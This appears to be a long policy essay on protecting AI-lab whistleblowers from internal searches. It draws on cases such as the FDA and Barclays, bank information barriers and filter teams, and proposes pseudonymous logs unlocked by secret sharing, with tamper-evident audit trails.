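The letters also exposed a general problem with anonymous reports. Even if a company believes its policy protects only employees, it can't know whether the author is an employee without identifying them, which is what the policy is supposed to prevent. The safe course is to treat every unsigned complaint as if an employee had written it.

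The regulators punished the search even though nobody identified the author and there is no evidence that anyone suffered retaliation. Under California's retaliation law, by contrast, a search alone is probably not enough for a claim.

### What carries over to a private lab

An AI lab could easily repeat the FDA's mistakes. The monitoring software is already on its laptops, and when a manager asks whether security can find something out, security may say yes before anyone considers whether it should. The lab might also repeat the mistake with Internal Affairs. If it forbids its investigations team to look for people who use the hotline but leaves its system administrators free to answer an executive's questions, the administrators will end up doing the search.

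Labs are also better equipped than the FDA was to read what they collect. Its contractors had to review pictures by hand, which limited how much they could examine. A language model could read 80,000 pages in an afternoon and list every message to a lawyer or regulator. It could also be set to discard those messages before anyone saw them, much like the filter the committees' staff wanted from the FDA.

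The law transfers less well to AI labs. The US Constitution limits searches by the government as an employer, but not searches by a private company. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal staff, and the inspector general read its ban on retaliation as broad enough to include targeting someone for computer surveillance. A researcher at a lab in San Francisco has no equally clear argument against such surveillance. Inspectors general and the Special Counsel must by statute keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, with narrow exceptions, but US law places no comparable duty on a lab's security chief.

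The larger difference is in who could examine a search after the event.

| Outside body | What it could do in these cases | Nearest equivalent for a private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Interview staff, read internal files and publish findings | A board committee or hired reviewer, with whatever access the lab grants |
| Office of Special Counsel | Treat targeted monitoring as possible retaliation | A lawsuit by the employee, usually after a dismissal or other punishment |
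| Congress | Obtain testimony and some 70,000 documents from the FDA | The same powers, if a committee takes an interest |
| Bank regulators | Fine the bank and its chief executive | California's Attorney General or EU authorities, under laws written mainly for other purposes |

A lab could create an inspector general, but that alone would not be enough to protect whistleblowers. The FDA and the Maritime Commission both kept monitoring after an inspector general had declined to help or objected. Inspectors general can also be fired. President Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, after Atkinson had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning the president. A lab's chief executive could presumably dismiss an internal watchdog even more easily, unless only the board had that power.

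Private companies have one advantage in that they can change their rules without waiting for a legislature. At its next meeting, a lab's board could forbid staff from trying to find out who wrote a safety report. The FDA took more than three years after it began monitoring to produce an interim policy.

Employees might never find out about a breach of such a ban. The FDA's surveillance became public when the scientists sued, and Barclays' board learned of Staley's search because an employee reported it. Staff at a lab with no outside inspector would depend on similar luck, and the colleague best placed to report an improper search would probably be someone on the security team.

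## Rules and roles that keep investigators away from a reporting employee's identity

An information barrier is a set of rules, roles and technical limits that keeps one group in an organisation from learning what another knows. To protect a reporting employee, a lab's barrier must specify who may open an investigation, who may see a report, and who may connect the two, for example by searching the access log for everyone who read the document that a report describes. At Barclays in 2016, the chief executive could in practice do all three. A lab needs people to investigate theft and people to read reports, so permission to connect a report to an investigation is the easiest of the three to withhold.

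### Barriers at banks and professional firms

Investment bankers know about mergers before the public does, and traders at the same firm could profit from that knowledge. A 1988 US law therefore required securities firms to have written procedures to prevent such misuse. NASD (1991), then the brokers' self-regulatory body, and the New York Stock Exchange set out what those procedures should contain. Firms were to keep bankers and their records separate from traders and theirs, and to supervise communication between the two groups. A banker who needed a research analyst's help could bring the analyst "over the wall". The firm had to record who had crossed, from which department, when, about which company and at whose request. It then treated the analyst as a temporary member of the banking side.

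A lab could keep the same record each time the people who handle reports consult the security team. Banks' experience suggests that much of this contact would still go unrecorded. SEC (2012) reported that examiners of 19 brokerage firms found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between staff who held confidential information and staff who could trade on it. *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* (Rocklen and Catalano, 2012) reports that some firms did not review the emails of their compliance and IT staff, who ran the barrier between these groups and could see both sides of it. Some had put bankers behind glass walls through which others could read their documents.

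Law firms use barriers when a newly hired lawyer has worked for the other side in a case. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the firm must promptly isolate that lawyer from the case, pay them no part of the fee and notify the former client in writing. The former client can ask for periodic certificates that the firm is complying. A lab could similarly post a certificate to an anonymous author's two-way inbox, stating that nobody had searched staff records in connection with the report.

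Courts are sceptical of barriers that a firm improvises. In 1998, Britain's House of Lords stopped the accountants KPMG from investigating money transfers out of a Brunei state agency. KPMG's forensic department had earlier worked for Prince Jefri, whose affairs the inquiry might touch. KPMG had assigned different staff and a separate office, but the judges thought this inadequate for people in one department who were used to working together. They said an effective barrier normally has to be an established part of a firm's structure. OpenAI's Security team handles some reports of misconduct. If it also investigated a leak on the same subject, a barrier that OpenAI set up after the report arrived would have much the same weakness as KPMG's.

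### The parts of a barrier

A lab could build its barrier from six parts. None is secure against everybody, so it matters who could set each one aside.

| Part | Failure it prevents | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel owned by a board committee or outside counsel | The managers whom a report criticises read it first | The full board, or whoever hires and pays the counsel |
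| Written ban on trying to identify authors | Staff run a search because a manager asked and nobody had told them not to | Whoever can amend or waive the policy |
| Legal check before any search by name | An analyst goes through a colleague's records on a hunch | The general counsel, or the chief executive above them |
| Stated purpose for each search | A search for a thief becomes a search for a critic | Whoever may approve a new purpose |
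| Recusal of accused managers | The accused direct the inquiry | Subordinates who obey them anyway |
| Outside review of completed searches | Breaches of the other rules stay secret | Whoever controls the records that the reviewer receives |

**Ownership of the channel.** Outside counsel are less independent than they sound, because their client is the company, not the employee, and a client can normally ask its lawyers what they have learned. The engagement letter should therefore name the board committee as the only body that may instruct counsel, and forbid counsel to disclose a reporting employee's identity.

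Official guidance on running a reporting channel is fairly detailed about what report handlers should do. ISO 37002, an international guideline from 2021, is based on trust, impartiality and protection, but it is voluntary and offers no certification. Australia's corporate regulator advises companies to remove personal details from a report, refer to the whistleblower in gender-neutral terms, and ask them which facts might identify them. It also advises against sending case documents to a shared printer. These precautions help against a careless report handler, but they do not stop an analyst who has never seen the report from identifying the whistleblower through access logs.

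A ban on trying to identify a reporting employee has to apply to everyone who can search, including system administrators and suppliers, to avoid the gap in the FDA's rule. It also has to define what counts as trying to identify someone. Harvard's *Policy on Access to Electronic Information* (2014), a draft that followed a scandal over email searches, offers a useful definition. It counted automatic logs as a user's information, except when the university looked at them "without identifying or seeking to identify any particular user". Under a similar definition, a lab's security team would need approval to find out whose account had sent data from a server overnight, but not to count how many gigabytes had left.

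A legal check on searches can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, as one did at Harvard. In September 2012, administrators were looking for the source of a leak about a student cheating inquiry. According to Harvard Magazine's *An assessment of the report detailing Harvard’s e-mail investigations* (2013), a university lawyer told IT staff to search only the delivery logs of emails, which show the sender, recipient, subject and time. But the lawyer did not fully understand how the searches worked and had not seen a faculty privacy policy that nobody in the legal office seems to have known about. IT staff found that they could not search the subject lines of accounts the university maintained, so under time pressure they looked for emails to and from a *Boston Globe* reporter, which neither the lawyers nor the administrators had told them to do. The leak inquiry concerned 17 resident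 deans, but the searches ran across about 31,000 accounts.

An analyst at a lab who could not find who had opened a file might decide to search for everyone who had emailed METR. A lawyer's approval is therefore of limited use unless it specifies the exact query and staff must get new approval if that query fails.

Microsoft tried a stricter check. While investigating a theft of its code in 2012, it had read the Hotmail account of the person who received the code. In *Strengthening our policies for investigations* (2014), Microsoft promised to search an account only if a legal team separate from the investigators, and then an outside lawyer who had been a federal judge, found that the evidence could justify a court order. It also promised to publish the number of such searches. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the plan "doubles down" on indefensible conduct. The former judge would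 also have worked for Microsoft and would not have heard from the account holder. Eight days later, Microsoft changed its policy again, to refer suspected theft to law enforcement instead of inspecting customers' data itself (Cherry, 2014, *Privacy Policies for Microsoft-Hosted Services Evolving*).

Microsoft's promises covered customers, not staff. Referring cases to the police also wouldn't suit many leak inquiries, because police need a suspected crime and a breach of company policy often isn't one. A lab could more easily adopt the standard of evidence, by refusing to search an employee's messages unless an outside lawyer agreed that the evidence would satisfy a judge.

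A stated purpose restrains investigators only if it is narrow. Harvard's draft listed five purposes, including "internal investigations of misconduct", and noted that the list was not exhaustive. At OpenAI, whose policy calls media leaks misconduct, a purpose that broad would permit almost any search for a journalist's source. A purpose such as "find out how this file reached that outside account" is much better, because an analyst who comes across a draft safety complaint would have no reason to keep reading it.

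**Outside review.** Harvard set up a faculty-led committee, the *Electronic Communications Policy Oversight Committee*, to review searches after they happen. The committee publishes yearly summaries, and this table covers four years of them.

| Year | Searches reviewed | For legal process and litigation | For misconduct investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| 2016 | 51 | 18 | 5 |
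| 2017 | 51 | 32 | 6 |
| 2018 | 39 | 31 | 3 |

The legal category grew from about a quarter of the searches to nearly four fifths. The 2014 draft let the general counsel's office run these searches without independent authorisation. If the final policy kept that exception, most searches in 2018 could have bypassed the normal approval. The committee thought the jump in 2016 probably came from better record-keeping, which is plausible but also suggests that it had missed some searches in earlier years. A reviewer who gets a list from the people under review can't know what is missing, and so needs a copy of the search records directly from the system that creates them.

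### Filter teams

Investigators sometimes have good reason to search a device that also holds material they must not see. US prosecutors face this problem when they seize a lawyer's files, since conversations between lawyers and clients are usually privileged. They often use a filter team, a second group of prosecutors or agents who read the material first, hold back what is privileged and pass on the rest. Dincher (2023) traces the official practice to a 1995 Justice Department memo about searches of lawyers' offices, and notes that prosecutors now use it well beyond those cases. The department's manual, quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Tainted Practice*, calls for a team that has no part in the investigation and discloses nothing until the lawyer in charge of the team says so.

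A lab could use the same method on a phone. An outside lawyer would search it for messages to one named contact and give investigators only those, leaving out anything sent to a regulator, a lawyer or the hotline. The list of protected recipients would be the same for every employee, so it would not reveal who had written to them.

Filter teams have a poor record when they work for the same organisation as the investigators. Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm that defends people in such cases, complains that the two groups "are not truly walled off" because investigators brief the filter team and answer its questions. Some of this contact is hard to avoid, because a reader who knows nothing about a case can't tell which messages matter. A federal appeals court, quoted by BCLP, warned that filter lawyers share the government's interest in pursuing the investigation and will occasionally make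 mistakes or break ethical rules. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, Panama's former ruler, the filter team gave investigators tapes of his conversations with his lawyers.

Even a filter team that follows its procedure exactly can be unfair if the procedure leaves every decision to one side. *Fox in the Privilege Henhouse* (Presnell on Privileges, 2022) describes a 2022 Mississippi case in which prosecutors set up a team without asking the court or consulting the person whose files they had seized. The team alone decided what was privileged and sent the rest to investigators, with no time for objections. The court stopped the process and changed it.

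In February 2026, Magistrate Judge William Porter refused to let any filter team search devices that the FBI had seized from Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, during the investigation of the contractor Aurelio Perez-Lugones. Kunzelman (2026) reported that Porter barred an "unsupervised, wholesale search" and decided to review the devices himself. Vile (2026), in *Washington Post Reporter and Limits of Governmental Search of Electronic Devices*, quotes Porter's view that the risk of error is greater when a filter team's "institutional interests are so directly at odds" with press freedom.

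A lab's interests may be just as opposed to those of an employee who has reported it. Porter could take the review away from the Justice Department because he didn't work for it. Podgor and Metcalf (2023) discuss the usual alternative, in which a court appoints an outside lawyer, called a special master, to do the review. A lab's board committee could hire a retired judge on similar terms, with a fixed contract that management cannot end. The committee should also let the employee see what the reviewer proposes to hand over and object before investigators receive it.

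### The exclusion problem

Telling investigators to leave a reporting employee alone, the simplest protection, would reveal who the employee is. If the report is anonymous, the lab could instead tell investigators to leave a document alone, but they would then know that somebody had reported something about it and could look for its readers.

Banks have a similar problem with unannounced mergers. NASD distinguished a restricted list, which firms circulate widely to stop staff trading certain shares, from a watch list, which only a few compliance staff see and use to monitor trading. A trader who sees a company appear on the restricted list may guess that a deal is coming. The watch list avoids this because it doesn't change what traders are allowed to do. NASD also warned that the scope and form of a request for information can tip off the person who receives it.

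A lab could adapt the watch list by sending every proposed search of staff records to a third party, such as a law firm hired by the board committee. Investigators would submit the query, its purpose and their evidence. The third party would reply "approved" or "not approved", without reasons, whether or not a reporting employee was involved. Replies should also take the same time, because if they usually take two hours, one that takes three days suggests that a reporting employee is involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests that when inspectors interview a lab's staff, every employee's visit should last equally long, so that whistleblowers don't stand out by staying longer.

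#### What a refusal gives away

Identical wording alone doesn't hide who wrote a report. In the earlier example, 24 people had opened a document in the ten days before a report about it. Suppose an investigator asks to search each person's laptop in turn, and the screener, who knows who wrote the report, refuses only the search of the author's laptop. The investigator then has 23 approvals and one refusal, and the refusal identifies the author.

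Refusing some other requests helps a little. If the screener also refuses 20% of the searches of people who didn't write the report, because the evidence is thin, it will refuse about 4.6 of those 23 searches on average. The chance that a refused person is the author is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4.6), or about 18%, up from about 4% before the investigator asked. The approvals do as much damage as the refusals, because they rule out the other 18 or so people.

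Computer scientists met the same problem in databases that answer questions about a group but must not reveal any individual's figure. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example with three secret numbers. A user learns that their sum is 15, then asks for the largest. The database refuses because the answer would reveal a secret. The answer would do so only if all three numbers were 5, so the user can work out every number from the refusal.

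The remedy is to make the decision without using the secret. In simulatable auditing, the database refuses or answers based only on the questions and the answers it has already given. The user has the same information and could have predicted a refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new.

For a lab, this means a standing rule that the screener can apply from the investigator's request alone. For example, the screener could refuse any search for the readers of a safety evaluation unless there is evidence that a copy left the company by a route other than a reporting channel. The screener would then refuse or approve all 24 searches together, and would give the same answer if nobody had reported anything. The screener would not need to know who had reported, so one fewer person could reveal the name. The rule has to be in force before any report arrives. If the screener allowed searches on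 a document on Monday and refused them on Tuesday, investigators could guess that a report had arrived in between.

A standing rule will sometimes approve a search that exposes a reporting employee, when there is real evidence that a file was stolen. To reduce that risk, the screener could run the search and pass on only evidence of theft. But if investigators already know that the employee sent something somewhere, "nothing relevant found" can suggest that it was a report. If the screener closes 50 such cases a year and two involve reports, a closed case has a 4% chance of involving one. If it closes only four and two still involve reports, the chance is 50%. Closed cases therefore protect reporting employees only if many of them have other innocent explanations, which is a good reason to screen every search and not just the sensitive ones.

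#### Why random answers help less here

Economists have proposed making decisions based on reports partly random. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) showed that if an authority responds too directly to an informant's report, the accused can work out who informed and threaten that person. Richter and Kusner based their random audits on this idea.

Randomness suits audits better than searches, because an unneeded audit wastes some of a regulator's time, whereas an approved search can expose the person the rule is meant to protect. Suppose the screener refuses 20% of searches of other people and 30% of searches of the report's author. A refused person then has only about a 6% chance of being the author, so the refusal reveals little. But the screener still approves 70% of searches of the author, and those searches may turn up the report itself.

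### Four cases that test the barrier

#### An alert fires before anyone knows about the report

If an employee copies two paragraphs from a restricted evaluation into a draft complaint, and the data-loss software alerts an analyst, it is the analyst's job to review the alert. A rule that protects "reports" doesn't apply, because nobody has received a report yet.

The lab can reduce this risk by sending alerts about protected recipients to the screener before an analyst sees them. That works for the hotline and for regulators' known addresses, but not for a draft on the employee's own laptop. An analyst who reads such a draft can't be made to forget it, so the best remaining option is to treat them as a bank treats an employee brought across its information barrier. The lab would record what the analyst saw, forbid them to discuss it and remove them from any investigation of the same subject.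 This would limit the leak to one person, but it would work less well in a security team of four, where colleagues would notice the analyst's removal and wonder about it.

#### The report attaches restricted files

Whoever handles the report must check whether the attachments are genuine, but asking security about a marked page could expose the employee who sent it. Instead, the board committee could request all the lab's safety evaluations every quarter and compare the attachments with its own copies. Because the request is routine, it would not alert anyone to the report.

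The barrier should not cover every file that someone might attach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes agreeing in advance on what whistleblowers may send. They could describe a suspected violation and point to evidence, but could not transfer models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. A lab could set a similar rule, letting employees attach evaluation results but not model weights. If someone did send weights to an outside address, the screener could approve a search to find out how they left, starting from the transfer record, while the report stayed with the committee.

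This separates the copying from the complaint, but the same person did both, so an investigation of the transfer may well identify the author. If it does, the barrier can't keep the name secret, but it can still keep the report's contents from the people who decide whether to punish the copying.

#### The report accuses the head of security or the chief executive

If a report accuses the head of security, recusal alone achieves little, because the analysts still depend on that person for their pay and promotion. An outside firm would have to run any search. Recusal can also reveal that a report exists, because a head of security whom the board suddenly excludes from one case will guess why. It would be safer if the head of security never approved searches of named staff on safety matters, so that a new report would not change who approves them.

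A report about the chief executive should go straight to the board committee, and the security team needs a standing order to refuse the chief executive's requests about the employee who made it. This works only if the committee is independent. On a small board where the chief executive chose most of the directors, an employee would have more reason to go to a regulator instead.

#### A thief files a report to gain protection

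Suppose an engineer uploads 1,000 files to a personal account and later learns that security has noticed. The engineer then sends the hotline a complaint about a skipped safety test, attaches three of the files, and says the copying was to gather evidence.

The screener asks whether the evidence would justify the search if no report existed. An upload log showing 1,000 files plainly would, so an employee who has filed a report can still be investigated. Exempting reporting employees from investigation would let anyone gain immunity by filing a report. During screening, the security team can block further transfers from the account without knowing about any complaint.

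The engineer's story is also easy to check by comparing the files copied with those attached to the report. An employee who copied three relevant files and attached all three has probably told the truth, while one who copied 1,000 and attached three must still explain the other 997. Even a thief's report of skipped tests may be accurate, so the committee should investigate it whatever happens to its author. The barrier passes this test more easily than the others, which weakens the common objection that protecting reporting employees would shelter spies.

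### When one executive commands both teams

At most companies, the head of security and the people who handle reports both answer, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive. The main dispute about internal barriers is whether they can protect a reporting employee's identity when one person has authority over both sides.

Banking practice suggests that a barrier between two teams can work even when both answer to the same chief executive. Regulators accept barriers between bankers and traders at large banks, where one chief executive oversees both. A chief executive rarely runs a search personally, and a written ban gives whoever is asked to do it a reason to refuse and a way to justify the refusal later. Even at Barclays, where chief executive Jes Staley asked the security team to identify a whistleblower, the team stopped the first time colleagues challenged the request. Most threats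 to anonymity probably come from curious managers and from administrators who answer any question they are asked, rather than from a vengeful chief executive, and ordinary rules work fairly well against both groups. Someone must also be able to settle an urgent dispute if the two teams disagree while a theft is under way.

Banks also provide evidence against relying on information barriers. SEC staff found that senior executives at some of the firms they examined, known in the industry as "above-the-wall", could receive confidential information from one unit while overseeing another that might profit from it, with few or no restrictions. More recently, the SEC sued a broker-dealer, alleging that its traders had unrestricted access to customers' confidential information while the firm publicly described controls on it, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer Over Information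 Barrier Failures*. If barriers fail even where regulators can demand records and bring cases, a lab's barrier is likely to fail more often because no regulator inspects it.

Banks can also detect breaches in a way that labs can't. If confidential news of a merger reaches a trader, it tends to lead to an unusual trade, which compliance staff can spot by comparing trades with the watch list. A chief executive who learns a reporting employee's name may do nothing measurable, and the employee may just get duller work the following year. A lab therefore has to catch the breach when someone searches for the name, because it may see no sign of it later.

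The defenders are right about nearly everyone except a determined chief executive, where the critics have the stronger case. A lab can reduce this weakness by ensuring that nobody the chief executive can dismiss has the power to connect a report with staff records. The board committee would appoint and pay the screener, only the committee could end the contract, and each search would need the screener's approval. Even then, the chief executive could ask an administrator with full access to the logs to run the search without telling the screener, and only the administrator's refusal would prevent it.

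## Logs that cannot be searched by name without several people's consent

In pseudonymous logging, software replaces each user's name with a code such as K-418 before anyone can read the entry, and several people must consent before the code can be turned back into a name. If a chief executive persuades one administrator to search the log, that administrator can hand over only codes.

Security staff can do most of their work with codes, such as K-418, in place of names. A rule that raises an alert when an account sends 300 gigabytes from a weights server works just as well on a coded account, and the system can end the session without anyone knowing whose it is. The name matters afterwards, when somebody has to find out whether an engineer was running a backup and decide whether to call the police.

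### From suspicious events to key holders

The idea comes from research on intrusion detection, software that watches for break-ins and misuse. In *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection* (2000), Biskup and Flegel built the condition for revealing a name into the codes that replace users' names, rather than relying on outside safeguards or on people who might themselves abuse the logs. Each code also serves as a piece of the key to the user's name, so an analyst gains a piece with every suspicious event and can work out the name only once there are enough pieces.

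*Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* explains that this threshold counts events, not people. It would protect most employees who report concerns, because reading a safety evaluation isn't a step in copying model weights. But it gives considerable power to whoever defines a suspicious event. If someone added "opens a failed evaluation, then reads the reporting policy" to the list, the system would automatically reveal the names of likely whistleblowers without anyone's approval.

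Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009), in *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, changed the design to require a group's consent to recover some names, in work that grew out of an internal project at the software company SAP. They kept automatic recovery for known patterns of attack. For behaviour that looks wrong but fits no known pattern, the company chooses a group in advance and gives each member a share of the key, so that they can recover a name only by acting together. They argued that sending every case to the group would overwhelm it and weaken security. For a related fraud-detection system, they wanted the data protection officer and the works council, which represents staff in German companies, to help write the rules. A lab could give its board committee the same role.

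### Splitting a key among three people

Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides the key. For example, someone hiding the number 7 could pick a random multiplier, say 5, and use the formula f(x) = 7 + 5x modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each person gets the result for a different x.

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share (modulo 17) |
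|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Counsel to the board committee | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Outside party | 3 | 22 | 5 |

The secret is the value at x = 0, and any two shares lead back to it:

- Security and counsel see the value go from 12 to 0 in one step. That is a change of −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. One step back from 12 gives 12 − 5 = 7.
- Counsel and the outside party see it go from 0 to 5. Two steps back from 0 give −10, which equals 7 modulo 17.
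- Security and the outside party see it go from 12 to 5 in two steps. That is −7, or 10 modulo 17, so each step is 5, and one step back from 12 again gives 7.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Security knows that the value at x = 1 is 12. If the secret were 0, the multiplier would be 12. If it were 1, the multiplier would be 11, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Every secret fits exactly one multiplier, and the multiplier was chosen at random, so security has no reason to prefer one secret to another. It could still guess right one time in 17, which is why real keys have about 78 digits.

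In this simple version, two holders who combine their shares both learn the 7. If it unlocks every name in the log, approving one search approves all of them. Petersen (2018) built a prototype that avoids this by never reassembling the key. Each holder uses a share to partly decrypt one name. The name is readable only when their results are combined, so the holders have to agree again for each new name. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) note that NIST, the US standards agency, is now standardising this family of techniques, which should make it easier for a lab to buy a tested version.

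### A theft alert and an improper request

At 2:10 one morning, K-418 starts sending data from a weights server to an unfamiliar address. The software ends the session and blocks further transfers. An analyst sees the code, the server, the destination and the volume, and sends them to the committee's counsel. Counsel agrees that the evidence would justify a search whether or not anyone had filed a report. Security and counsel then apply their shares to reveal the name. The outside party takes no part in this and reads the record in the morning.

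The following week, an executive asks security who has opened the evaluation of a failed safety test. Security can produce 60 codes but can't unlock any of them with its share alone. Counsel refuses to help unlock them because it finds no sign that a copy left the company, and the outside party also refuses. To get the names, the executive would have to persuade one of these two, and only the board committee can dismiss either of them.

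Requiring all three shares rather than two makes an improper request less likely to succeed, but makes it more likely that security can't get a name in an emergency. Suppose counsel and the outside party each have an independent 10% chance of giving in to an improper request. The request succeeds 19% of the time if security needs only one of them, and 1% of the time if it needs both. If each also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, security fails to get a name 1% of the time when it needs only one of them, and 19% of the time when it needs both.

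The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes its announcement that one trustee had irretrievably lost his part. The association voided the election and switched to requiring only two of the three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). It could hold the vote again, but a lab that lost a share under a rule requiring all three could never again read the names in its old logs, even to identify a thief, so two of three is probably the better choice for a lab too.

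Two of three also lets counsel and the outside party unmask someone without security, which matters when the suspect works there.

If counsel takes two hours to answer and nothing has stopped the transfer, a thief on a one-gigabit connection can copy about 900 gigabytes, perhaps the whole model. A ten-megabit cap reduces that to 9 gigabytes. An automatic cut-off ends the transfer within seconds of the alert, however long it takes to identify the person. A lab with these defences can therefore wait for consent, and it can shorten the delay by paying counsel and the outside party to be on call. Waiting is riskier when the thief already has the files and is about to leave the country, as Linwei Ding was.

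Suspending access can itself expose people, because an investigator who suspends K-207 by hand can learn who that is by seeing who calls the IT help desk. An investigator should therefore need the same consent to suspend someone's access as to see their name, unless preset rules about outgoing data trigger the suspension.

### Products that already replace names with codes

Companies can buy part of this today. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management shows analysts codes such as ANON2340 instead of names by default, and hides job titles and departments. It also lets a company have different people write detection rules and read alerts. SAP's Enterprise Threat Detection codes the data before loading it for analysis, according to SAP's training material, and staff can recover a name with "special authorization" if there is evidence of misuse.

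Both products protect names through access permissions rather than a key divided among several people. An administrator can turn off Purview's coding in its settings, which reveals the names of everyone with a current or past alert. Microsoft warns that even with the coding on, names remain visible inside files and their metadata, on the dashboard of an AI tool that ranks alerts, and in exports to its legal search software.

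Microsoft (2026) announced in May 2026 that analysts would also be able to read what staff type into AI assistants, and the answers, when a risk indicator flags the exchange. The user's name stays coded, but an employee who asks an assistant to help word a safety complaint may well mention details that identify them, such as their team, their manager and the test they ran. No AI lab is publicly known to have gone further and split the key to its staff logs among several people.

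### Leaving the reporting channel out of the logs

Replacing names with codes isn't enough to protect people who visit the hotline. If the network log shows K-207 connecting a minute before a report arrives, and investigators later identify K-207 in an unrelated theft inquiry, they also learn who wrote the report. It is safer not to record the visit at all.

A public hospital in Perugia, Italy, kept firewall logs of connections to its whistleblowing software, and these logs could identify the people who used it. In April 2022, Italy's data protection authority fined the hospital and its software supplier €40,000 each, according to a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. The fines also covered other failings, including the hospital's failure to assess the privacy risks. In a similar case, the authority fined an airport company and its supplier more than €60,000 in total.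 Global Law Experts reports that logs in that case tracked employees who opened the reporting application from the company network. These fines would be small for an AI lab, but the cases show that European employers can be liable for logs that could expose a whistleblower, even when another firm wrote the software.

The lab has to exclude the channel from every layer of logging: the firewall, the record of website lookups, the server that decrypts traffic, the data-loss software and the program on each laptop. A single forgotten layer can still record who used the channel, and a software update can switch recording back on without anyone noticing. An outside reviewer could catch this by filing test reports from several work laptops each quarter and asking the security team to find any trace of them. A gap in the logs can also point to the person who filed a report, if their laptop's otherwise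 continuous record goes blank for six minutes just before the report arrives. If every laptop contacts the channel automatically at random times, such gaps become too common to identify anyone.

A thief could try to send secrets out through the unmonitored channel. If the form accepts 20,000 characters at a time, sending a terabyte would take about 50 million messages. A valuable training method might fit in one message, but that message would go to the board committee's counsel, so the thief would need an accomplice there. The risk is greater if the lab exempts the hotline supplier's whole website from monitoring, because a thief could open an account with the supplier and send secrets to it unobserved. The exemption should therefore cover only the lab's own form.

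### Deleting records early

Deleting logs on a schedule prevents later searches of them. Italy's data protection authority treats 21 days as the normal limit for keeping email metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when. In April 2025 it fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000 for keeping that metadata for 90 days and browsing logs for a year without the safeguards Italian law requires (ADVANT Nctm, *Metadata, the Italian Data Protection Authority intervenes*, 2025). The region had neither a union agreement nor the labour authority's permission (DLA Piper, *Italy the Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata*, 2025). It had also kept help-desk records with employees' identifiers for nearly ten years. At a lab, such records would show whose session the software had cut off. The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative, so no employee had to discover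 the logs first (Garante Privacy, 2025).

A 21-day limit on all records would have ruined Google's case against Ding, which depended on upload records up to 19 months old. But a lab can set different limits for different records. It could keep records of files leaving the company for two years and delete records of who read a safety evaluation after three weeks. A search of the access logs would then miss an employee who waited a month before reporting, but could still find one who reported within days. The lab would also lose the ability to establish who had read about a training method that later turned up at a rival.

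Early deletion fails if copies survive in backups or in an analyst's exported spreadsheet. An executive who expects a complaint can also order staff to preserve the log "for legal reasons" before the three weeks are up. Such orders should go to the key holders, like any other request that could reveal someone's name.

### A record of the investigators' own searches

A lab should keep the record of who searched the logs, for what, and with whose approval much longer than the logs themselves. Assmuth, Liebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* that attackers have a strong incentive to target an audit trail because it can get them caught. Here, the person with a reason to tamper might be the administrator who ran an improper search.

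The usual defence is to chain the entries together, so that changing one changes the final result, and to give an outside party a copy of that result. Suppose the numbers 4, 9 and 2 represent three searches. Starting from zero, the system multiplies the previous result by 3, adds the next number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The results are 4, 21 and 65, and the lab sends the 65 to the outside party. If an administrator later deletes the middle search, the outside party will get 14 instead of 65 when it recomputes the chain, and will know that someone has altered the record.

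With numbers this small, the administrator could invent a different set of searches that also ended in 65. Real systems use functions that make finding such a substitute practically impossible. Someone could still delete an entry before the latest result is sent, so the lab should send each result immediately rather than in a nightly batch.

The chain proves that nobody changed the entries, but not that every search produced an entry. An administrator can copy the raw log to another machine and search it there without creating one. A lab can make this harder by encrypting the stored logs so that only the official search system can read them, though whoever maintains that system remains a risk.

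An investigator can also record an improper search under a respectable purpose. If one of 400 searches a year is improper and a reviewer examines 40 at random, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it. It would be better to review every search that involves a safety evaluation, however routine the stated reason. The reviewer, too, should see codes instead of names, or the record of searches becomes a list of suspects. Purview already logs its administrators' actions, but that record is in the company's own account, so outsiders can see it only if the company agrees.

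### How names get back in

People are easy to recognise from their habits, even under a pseudonym. Suppose the logs show that K-207 arrives at 6:40, edits the evaluation team's budget and is absent for the same two weeks as a colleague on honeymoon. A manager who saw a month of these entries could identify K-207 without any key. Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues (2019) accept in *PEEPLL* that complete protection is probably impossible and aim only to reduce exposure.

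One way to reduce it is to change the codes often. In Petersen's prototype, a code can expire after a set time or number of uses, and *Multilaterally Secure Ubiquitous Auditing* uses short-lived codes for logs of where members of mission-critical teams have been. But behaviour analytics needs months of history, and if codes change daily, the software can't link the thefts of someone who takes a little each day. A lab could let the software track a lasting code that no human sees, and give analysts a fresh code with each alert. The analysts would then have less context for judging whether an alert was false.

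If the software computes each code from the username with a known formula, anyone can run all 3,000 usernames through the formula and match the results to the codes in the logs, which takes a computer less than a second. Zimmer and colleagues therefore prefer random codes, issued by a separate "vault" that holds the list of names. They put the coding step as close as possible to each system that produces records, and keep the components apart so that a break-in at one doesn't expose everything. They leave to future work the procedure for unmasking someone, which is the part a whistleblower would most want to know about.

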